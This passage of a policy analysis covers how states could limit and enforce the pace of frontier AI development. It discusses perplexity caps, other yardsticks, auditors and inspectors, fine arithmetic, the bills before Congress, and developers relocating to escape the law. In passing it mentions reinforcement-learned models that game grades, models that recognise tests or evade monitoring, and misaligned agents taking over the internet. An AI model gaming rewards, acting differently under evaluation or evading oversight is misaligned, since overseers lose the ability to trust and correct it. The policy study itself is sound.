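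A developer could also deliberately worsen its score by changing the training in ways that don't weaken the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require auditors who can read the training code and try to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

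Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. A model that learns from grades can learn to get high grades without doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. As in Texas, the limit would encourage a substitute, but drilling extra wells was only wasteful, while reinforcement learning may be more dangerous than the pretraining the law restricts.

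The tokenizer problem gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike perplexity limits, but OpenAI's data support Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would not have restricted the reasoning models that followed.

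Still, Kaplan's examples all date from 2024 and 2025, when pretraining was barely improving. It is now improving faster than at any time in OpenAI's published record, so a limit on it would restrain more today than it would have then. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal for similar reasons. They accept that it is incomplete and that further reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they expect that extending a first standard will be easier than creating one.

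Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Other ways to measure progress

Tests of what models can do come closest to measuring what a legislature cares about, but they become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their results. METR's time-horizon test estimates how long a task a model can finish half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It too has mostly run out of tasks that are hard enough, according to *My picture of the present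 in AI*.

An index that combines many tests stays useful longer than a single test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, while pretraining loss at OpenAI showed no such speed-up. But any test can fail if the model recognizes it and behaves differently, and Pachocki expects this to happen more often.

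AI's share of research work is the measure that matters most for recursive self-improvement, and it is the hardest to define. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't mean that research is eight times as fast, because writing code is only one part of it, and a developer could easily produce less code without slowing its research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, nevertheless thinks that AI's part in developing new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

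In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring effort instead of results. Each company would log every job on its chips and publish the share of its computing power that it spends on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it, and more than half of the paced company's computing power serves customers. Developers would have a strong incentive to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not withstand this, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a developer tried hard to cheat. The same logs could show whether a company was keeping to a waiting period.

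| Yardstick | When the state can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods need less of it every year |
| Perplexity | After pretraining | Blind to reinforcement learning, and easy to make look worse |
| Task-based tests | After training | They fill up, and models may recognize them |
| AI's share of research work | While research is under way | Nobody has an agreed definition |
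| Share of compute spent on capabilities | While research is under way | Developers can mislabel their work |

The middle column matters for the choice of law because a state that wants to stop a training run needs a measure that is available before the run ends. This rules out the tests that best capture what a model can do. A sensible law would probably use a low compute threshold to decide which developers it covers, and tests to decide what they may do with the finished model. No number in the table is good enough to be the only basis for a pace limit.

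### Could a floor that blocks release be enough?

Supporters of floors can reply that a strict floor slows the race without anyone having to measure its speed. In the earlier example, suppose that a hurried model has a chance f of failing a mandatory test, in which case its developer comes second, and that a model built at the normal pace always passes. Against a rival that doesn't sprint, a developer expects 7 − 6f from sprinting and 6 from keeping its normal pace, so it does better not to sprint if f is more than one in six. The floor reduces the gain from sprinting, which the cost of testing alone didn't do.

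A minimum safety standard also spares the state from deciding how fast AI should advance. A developer that solves its safety problems quickly can release quickly, while one that takes shortcuts has to go back and fix them. But this works only if models built in a rush fail the test more often than models built carefully. If the test is easy, or if testers can't detect the faults that rushing causes, both kinds of model pass and developers rush.

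Blocking release also leaves a developer free to use the model internally. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it turned to later models that it expected to be more capable, so frontier development continued while customers waited. A developer could still use a blocked model for months to help design its successor. For this reason, Amodei's later proposal covers internal training as well as release.

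Pre-release testing could make a pacing agreement harder to keep, because secrecy makes cheating worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A test that delays release by three months would hide a new model from rivals for that much longer. To offset this secrecy, testers would have to tell the regulator, and perhaps the rivals, roughly how capable the model was.

A floor that can block training starts to resemble the Altman-Brockman proposal, which lets developers pass a threshold once they have shown adequate safeguards. The two rules differ mainly when nobody knows how to test for a danger. A floor lets a model proceed if it passes the existing tests, even if it has dangers they don't cover, whereas a pace limit stops development at the threshold until someone shows that the safeguards are adequate. The floor will therefore appeal more to people who think testers understand the main risks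 than to people who expect unforeseen ones.

### What delay costs, and whether it buys safety

A pace limit delays safe models along with dangerous ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which it says is already helping find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks. It adds that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If a model would have led to a medicine that saves 1,000 lives a day, holding the model back for 90 days would mean 90,000 more deaths.

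Supporters of limits accept this and compare it with the disaster they fear. If that disaster would kill all 8 billion people, a delay that caused 90,000 deaths would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the probability of disaster by about one in 90,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the argument depends on whether delay reduces the risk at all.

A speed limit may slow safety research, because safety researchers use frontier models in their own work. It may also delay well-built AI, which Amodei expects to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious AI. A waiting period like Amodei's partly answers the first objection, since it can bar a new model from capabilities research and still allow it to do safety research.

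The other doubt is what Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Researchers would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, and would use them all at once when the state relaxed it or a developer broke it. If a limit on perplexity lasted six months and OpenAI's underlying progress continued at its 2026 rate, lifting the limit could release an improvement of 0.078 in log-perplexity in one step, about as much as OpenAI achieved in three and a half years at its earlier pace. Thieves could also take the unused methods in the meantime and pass them to someone the limit didn't bind.

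Larsen and colleagues conclude that the time gained probably outweighs the drawbacks of the jump, especially if the state lifts the limit gradually. They would much prefer to limit research on better pretraining methods as well as large training runs. That would shrink the overhang, but a regulator would then have to watch thousands of small experiments instead of just a few enormous ones.

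## What powers would a state need to enforce the law?

Whether a law sets safety standards or limits the speed of development, a developer tempted to break it will compare the gain with the expected loss. If the gain is G, the chance of detection is p and the fine is F, breaking the law loses money on average when p × F is greater than G.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forbidden training run would give a developer a head start worth $570 million, and that the state has a 50% chance of finding out. The fine must then exceed $1.14 billion, because the developer expects to pay it only half the time. The worse the state is at detection, the larger the fine has to be:

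| Chance of detection | Fine needed | Turnover at which 3% equals that fine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $633 million | $21 billion |
| 50% | $1.14 billion | $38 billion |
| 25% | $2.28 billion | $76 billion |
| 10% | $5.7 billion | $190 billion |

The last column applies to Europe. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat of this fine would deter a developer with a turnover above $38 billion, but not a start-up with a turnover of $1 billion, which would risk only $30 million.

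The fines in California's SB 53 are far too small. They go up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, so a developer certain to be caught would still keep more than 99.8% of its gain. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law of June 2026, would have allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A single violation would have to last more than three years for the fines to reach $1.14 billion.

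A lasting lead in AI might be worth far more than $570 million, and few companies could pay a fine large enough to outweigh it. The state can also take away the gain by ordering the developer to stop using the model. If a developer that gets caught keeps none of the gain, the fine needed to deter it falls from $1.14 billion to $570 million at 50% detection, and from $633 million to $63 million at 90%. At 10% the fine falls only from $5.7 billion to $5.1 billion, so a state that can stop a model still needs to be able to detect violations.

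Companies also obey laws out of habit, for fear of bad publicity, or because their staff would refuse to break them, so the real figures may be lower. But the tools that raise the chance of detection matter at least as much as the size of the fine.

### What companies and their staff disclose

The mildest tool is a duty to report incidents and risks, like the one in SB 53. This works for break-ins, because a company that hides one risks the victim going public first. It works badly for unreleased models, because nobody outside the company can tell when a report leaves something out. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and others wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

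A developer that has broken the law will confess only if it expects hiding the violation to cost more. Suppose the fine is $100 million and the developer puts the chance of discovery at 25%. Hiding the violation then has an expected cost of $25 million plus a quarter of any extra penalty for concealment, so the extra penalty must exceed $300 million to make confessing cheaper. The state could instead forgive part of the fine for companies that come forward, as antitrust agencies do for cartel members.

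Employees are a better source on what happens inside a company. SB 53 requires confidential channels for their safety concerns and protects them against retaliation. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the state has an 87% chance of hearing about it. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10%. Companies can therefore protect a secret by telling fewer people. Automation makes this easier, because AI agents can carry out a project with only a handful of researchers overseeing them. Employees who own valuable shares also have a reason to keep quiet.

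### Visiting auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would have required large developers to be audited every six months by a licensed private body called an independent verification organization. An auditor who sees only what is running on the day of the visit has a 50% chance of catching a secret three-month training run. If the company knows the date in advance, it can schedule the run between visits, and the chance drops to zero. An auditor can also search old computer logs, but the company keeps them.

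Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection has some merit, because a leaked training method would speed up any rival that obtained it.

Auditors also depend on the evidence companies give them. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its findings on automated AI research. Anthropic's case relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR could identify gaps in Anthropic's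 argument, but could not obtain the missing evidence by reviewing a written report.

METR had seen some of the hidden evidence through other work with Anthropic and did not judge whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. METR has since published a separate study of the company's pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

A developer can have a good reason to keep such evidence private, because details of how it speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. Any thorough inspection of a leading developer would run into this problem, so a state inspector needs the right to see the raw data and a duty to keep it secret from rivals. METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and readers can't check conclusions that rest on unpublished evidence. An official inspector could give the full evidence to a regulator in confidence,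 for use in a closed court hearing. Without such a procedure, a state that tried to enforce a pace limit might have to either lose its case or publish the methods that let the developer exceed the limit.

### Inspectors who stay

Embedded evaluators can see what a visiting auditor misses, such as a training run that starts the day after the audit, or a model that speeds up research for months before its release. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic, and that the White House's SI Force has given all frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator who reports weekly cuts the time a developer can race unseen to about a week.

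Amodei cites banking as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. The banks must open their records to these examiners, and confidentiality rules cover what the examiners learn. Regulators can then order a bank to change its practices, which evaluators who work at a company's invitation cannot do.

Access and legal power are not enough to ensure enforcement. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

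### Watching the chips

A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2024 would have put frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services under a single AI Safety Review Office. The same year, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made cloud companies check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

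A register of chips could reveal an unknown developer or a known developer's secret data center. It would show much less about how a known developer uses the chips it has declared. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second during training. Together they complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days and 10^25 in about 28 hours. The company could fit the smaller run into a weekend, between jobs for its customers. To catch it, inspectors would have to read the logs of what the chips were doing, as Dean and Larsen propose. Training spread over many small sites would be even harder to find.

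### Permission and orders to stop

A rule against releasing a model without approval nearly solves the problem of detection, because releases are public. If the state is certain to notice a violation, any fine above $570 million is enough to deter it in the example.

American developers already face an informal version of this rule. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's launch to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that the Trump administration cleared it for broad release in July. No statute required this, so OpenAI had no published standard to meet.

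The value of government approval depends on the quality of the testing behind it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology argues that compulsory testing before release would have real force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

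A release permit does not cover a model that the company keeps for itself. A training permit would cover that model too, but officials would have to decide before they had a model to test. They could look only at the developer's plans, its safeguards and how its previous models had behaved.

The strongest enforcement power is the power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be technically able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

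A company ordered to shut down a forbidden model after using it for two months still keeps the research ideas it got from the model. If the company keeps half of the $570 million gain despite the order, the fine needed at a 50% chance of detection rises from $570 million to $855 million.

### The bills before Congress

Four proposals in Congress would give the federal government some of these powers: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the magazine Reason described in November. None had become law by early December 2026.

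| Proposal | Regulator | Power to block | Power over pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New body in the Commerce Department | Government can block dangerous models | None |
| MONITOR Act | New body in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | New body in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Can require limits on growth in capabilities, or on the resources that go into development |
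| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Pauses advanced development |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent verification organizations to test models. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use, so it is the best suited of the three to detecting progress that a company does not disclose. It would also let CAISI require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

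The bills differ on who can act if the regulator doesn't. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue. Under the original FRONTIER Act of July, state attorneys general who opted in could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day alongside the federal government (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

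State laws provide another check. The draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping limits on the states made it harmful on balance. The newer FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE texts all leave stronger state laws in place. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE draft, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

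The SAFE draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, ten months after that window closes. Until then the secretary could halt a dangerous model but would probably have no evaluators inside the companies to identify such models.

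Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, inspectors would have to decide which systems have the forbidden traits. Reason magazine argued that the bill's definition already covers today's models. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

Companies that ask for a binding law may still prefer one with weak enforcement. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The outline Amodei published the following month goes further and would legally require embedded evaluators and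 speed limits.

### Courts, staff and political will

Developers could challenge most of these powers in court. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to admit them, although a judge can grant one without evidence of a specific violation. The Court exempts a few closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms. A law that puts inspectors permanently inside AI companies would have to add AI to those industries or make access a condition of a license, and a company could contest either.

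Large fines also take time to collect. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must go before a jury to win civil penalties for fraud. An AI regulator might have to do the same, and the delay would weaken deterrence. If a developer discounts future costs by 10% a year and the case lasts four years, the $1.14 billion fine would have to be $1.67 billion to deter as much as one paid immediately.

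Opponents of a license to release models could argue that a model is speech and that the state can't demand permission in advance. Nobody knows how the Supreme Court would rule. The SAFE draft's power to set pace limits may also face the objection that Congress left too much to the executive, which defeated the first federal ban on hot oil in 1935. The Court has upheld almost every such grant of power since, and Congress could reduce the risk by writing the limit, or a method for setting it, into the statute.

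The state would not need many inspectors. If five developers each released a frontier model every quarter, and testing each one took ten specialists six weeks, the testing would take 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 26 full-time staff. A resident team of ten at each company would add 50. Hiring these 76 people would be difficult because developers pay far more for their skills than the government does. CAISI's present form also rests on a decision by the commerce secretary, which a later secretary could reverse. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

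A government's unwillingness to enforce the law is harder to fix. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. President Trump has said that the country won't be putting on brakes, yet his administration held back GPT-5.6 and set the December deadline for auditors. It seems willing to intervene at its own discretion, without rules that bind both it and the companies. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

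Broad discretion over enforcement would let one president ignore the law and another use it against a company that had offended him. Congress can limit both dangers by writing fixed duties and deadlines into the statute. State attorneys general and victims would also still be able to bring cases if federal enforcement weakened. But victims can sue only after a model has done harm, and a state attorney general without inspectors inside the companies depends on reports and whistleblowers. Neither would do much to deter a developer that races in secret.

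## Could developers move to escape the law?

A state can inspect and fine only the companies it can reach. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies would move AI development to countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this warning and disputes the underlying belief that safety rules slow developers prohibitively.

A developer could try to escape the law by moving its headquarters abroad, training its models in foreign data centers, withholding its products from a strict market, or settling in the laxest state of a federation such as the United States. None of these moves ends all of a government's leverage, because the government may still control a departed company's access to customers, legal status or supply of chips.

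### What keeps a company within reach

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A San Francisco developer with customers in Paris has the same duties as a French one, and moving to Singapore would not change them. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws also apply based on the user's location, regardless of where the company is registered.

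The Supreme Court has let California use its market like this before. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, but the Court rejected the challenge. The farmers could keep using small pens if they sold the pork elsewhere. Market access has the same weakness as a way to slow an AI race, because developers could keep building models that break California's rules and sell them elsewhere.

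A state can also regulate its own companies abroad. Since 1977 the United States has been able to prosecute American companies that bribe foreign officials. Congress would have to state explicitly that an AI law applies abroad, because American courts presume that statutes apply only within the country. A developer could try to escape the law by reincorporating abroad, as dozens of American companies did to lower their taxes. In 2004 Congress began taxing a new foreign parent as American if the old company's shareholders still owned at least 80% of it, and an AI law could treat reincorporated developers as American in the same way. China has pursued a company that actually relocated. Manus, a maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and when Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry reviewed the sale under Chinese export rules.

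Governments can also regulate the companies that supply developers' computing power. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the United States ordered an American cloud company to stop a training run, the run would stop even if the developer had moved its headquarters to Dubai.

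American companies also operate many data centers abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total value, and 56% of the value among projects meant for AI. The figures are rough, since the data end in 2024 and 36% of the value has no identified operator. Authority over an operator also does not guarantee control. If Washington told an American company to halt a run in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati government told it to continue, the outcome would depend on which government could hurt the company more.

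| Escape | What the developer gives up | What can still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving headquarters abroad | Some staff, and its standing at home | Market access, chips and cloud services |
| Training abroad | About two years, if the data center isn't built yet | Nationality, market access, chips and cloud services |
| Withholding products | Customers in that market | Nationality, if the strict country is its home |
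| Choosing a lax state | Very little | Federal law, and market access in stricter states |

### Leaving a market, or arriving late

Making market access depend on compliance works only if the customers are worth more to a developer than the advantage of escaping the law. In the earlier example of two developers, the first to release a model earns $10 billion, the second earns $4 billion, and a tie earns them $7 billion each. Suppose a fifth of those earnings come from Europe. If the EU requires tests costing $1 billion, a developer that complies and ties with its rival keeps $6 billion. If it abandons Europe and still ties, it keeps $5.6 billion, so it stays.

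Now suppose both models are finished and the EU makes the developers wait until the same later date. If the rule applies only to sales in Europe, a developer can release everywhere else immediately and lose a few months of European sales. To prevent this, the EU could bar from its market any company that released the model early in other countries. But a developer that accepted the bar and released first in the rest of the world would earn $8 billion, compared with $7 billion if it waited. The developer would wait only if Europe supplied more than 30% of its earnings.

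Past launches fit this pattern. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU the following spring, blaming an EU competition law for the delay. In 2024 Meta didn't release its image-processing Llama models in the EU, and the licence barred companies based there from using them. When Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then added privacy notices and age checks and restored access. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

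These companies delayed or withheld products, but they didn't move their headquarters or their training in response. This evidence is limited because the disputes were mostly about privacy and competition and predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Those duties are also mild compared with a pace limit, so we can infer little about how developers would respond to a stricter law from the fact that none moved to escape them.

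Developers can also stay in a market and arrange their work so that the law doesn't apply. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. A company could run its model outside the EU and have a person there read the output and make a decision that affects Europeans, then argue that nobody used the output in the EU. It could also move its training abroad to avoid EU copyright law. Most of the paper's examples are hypothetical because the EU AI Act was too new to have produced many real ones. Courts don't always accept such arguments. Google argued in an American court that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to photographs processed on remote servers, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded them in the state.

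### How quickly computing power can move

A company can change its legal address in months, but frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips in one place with enough electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

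*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models what makes a data center site attractive. For a 100-megawatt data center worth about $10 billion over its life, it estimates that opening a year late costs $543 million and that doubling the price of American electricity costs $441 million. Companies therefore build wherever they can switch chips on soonest. The average time from project approval to first operation is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year.

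A developer that wanted to train abroad would have to wait about two years for a new site or rent existing space. It would also have to compete for chips, whose production became the main limit on new computing power in 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips. Cheap electricity would do little to offset these obstacles. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing computing power varies by only 12–20%, because chips make up most of the cost and are priced globally. Modest worries about regulation, financing or trust can cancel a country's cost advantage.

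Money and people also tie developers to the United States. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, and a developer that moved abroad to escape a US law would still need partners like them. Staff are easier to move than data centers, but only if they want to go. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, but they could have stayed in San Francisco, and it would be harder to move them all to Abu Dhabi.

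Still, some computing power is moving. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes how permitting delays and crowded power grids in the United States increase the pressure to build abroad, particularly in the Gulf. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The risks of building there have since become clearer. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress said that Iran had targeted data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates, according to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will have about 15% of computing power, Europe 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with about 69%, barely less than today.

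These figures suggest that a law on AI models would drive less computing power abroad than a law on data centers, because rules about testing or waiting periods don't delay construction. A moratorium on new data centers would. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth among ten countries, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

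### What factories did

Economists have long studied whether strict environmental rules drive factories to places with lax ones, known as "pollution havens". *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties under strict federal air rules with counties under looser ones. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others, though some of those jobs moved to another county. Fewer firms went abroad, but *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that the same rules led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

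A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, concluded that regulation has real effects on trade, jobs and plant location, but that these are small compared with other influences and fall mainly on a few energy-intensive industries. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that one reason the effects are small is that the industries with the highest cleanup costs also tend to be the hardest to move.

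Like those industries, AI training needs expensive equipment and a lot of power, but escape is easier for AI developers because they can deliver their product over the internet. Cement makers stay near their customers because cement is expensive to ship, whereas a developer can train a model in Abu Dhabi and send a copy to California. The pollution studies also measure responses to rules that raised costs modestly, and a strict pace limit could cost a developer far more. The studies suggest that companies will move readily within a country and reluctantly between countries, but they don't show how a developer would respond if it believed the law was making it lose the race.

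### Can one state bind the industry?

Moving between American states is easy. Elon Musk moved Tesla's headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 and announced the same move for SpaceX in 2024. Companies can also incorporate in any state, wherever they operate, and many choose Delaware for its corporate law. But some AI safety laws apply wherever a developer's customers are, so a developer that moved to Texas would still have to obey California's SB 53 to serve Californians. Most would rather publish a safety framework than lose access to the country's largest state economy. A California limit on the pace of AI development would have much less effect, because the biggest training sites are already in other states.

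California's power also depends on Congress, since a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state one. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't invalidate any state law by itself, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, and the task force had filed no lawsuits when the firm wrote.

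The law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* named SB 53 among the likely targets and judged the government's legal theories "fragile or untested in application". The argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce has been harder to win since the pork decision. The argument that they violate the First Amendment is probably more dangerous to SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish things. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 overview from Addicting Info, treats Colorado as the test case in the courts. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by AI systems, so a ruling on it might not settle much about frontier safety.

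The White House has also pressed state legislators directly. It opposed a Utah Republican's bill that covered only developers training models with at least 10^26 operations and capped penalties at $1 million (The Next Web, 2026). In Congress, House Democrats rejected the draft Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on state laws, within hours of its release in June (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped write it, left the freeze out of her revised FRONTIER Act. In late November the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress had not overridden those laws by early December.

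Supporters of preemption make a serious argument that fifty sets of state rules could conflict, and that Californian legislators, whom voters in Ohio can't remove, would set policy for the whole country. That argument favors a single federal law, which the collective-action case also calls for. But if Congress blocked state laws without passing a strong law of its own, developers could avoid strong rules without moving.

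### How large the leak is

| Law | Safety floor | Pace limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Small | Small at first, larger as foreign sites open |
| European Union | Small for models sold there | Nearly total |
| California | Small, unless Congress or the courts intervene | Large |

About 72% of the world's recent computing power is in the United States, within reach of a US law. If American companies also operate about half of the 18% that lies outside both the United States and China, the law could reach roughly 81%. This estimate combines data from different years and assumes that Congress writes the law to cover American companies abroad. Most of the rest is in China, where the law would not apply even if no developer moved its headquarters.

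A delay before the law took effect would let more development move abroad. Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect until 18 months after the president signed it. A developer that won approval for an Emirati data center on the day of the signing could expect to open it about four months after those rules began.

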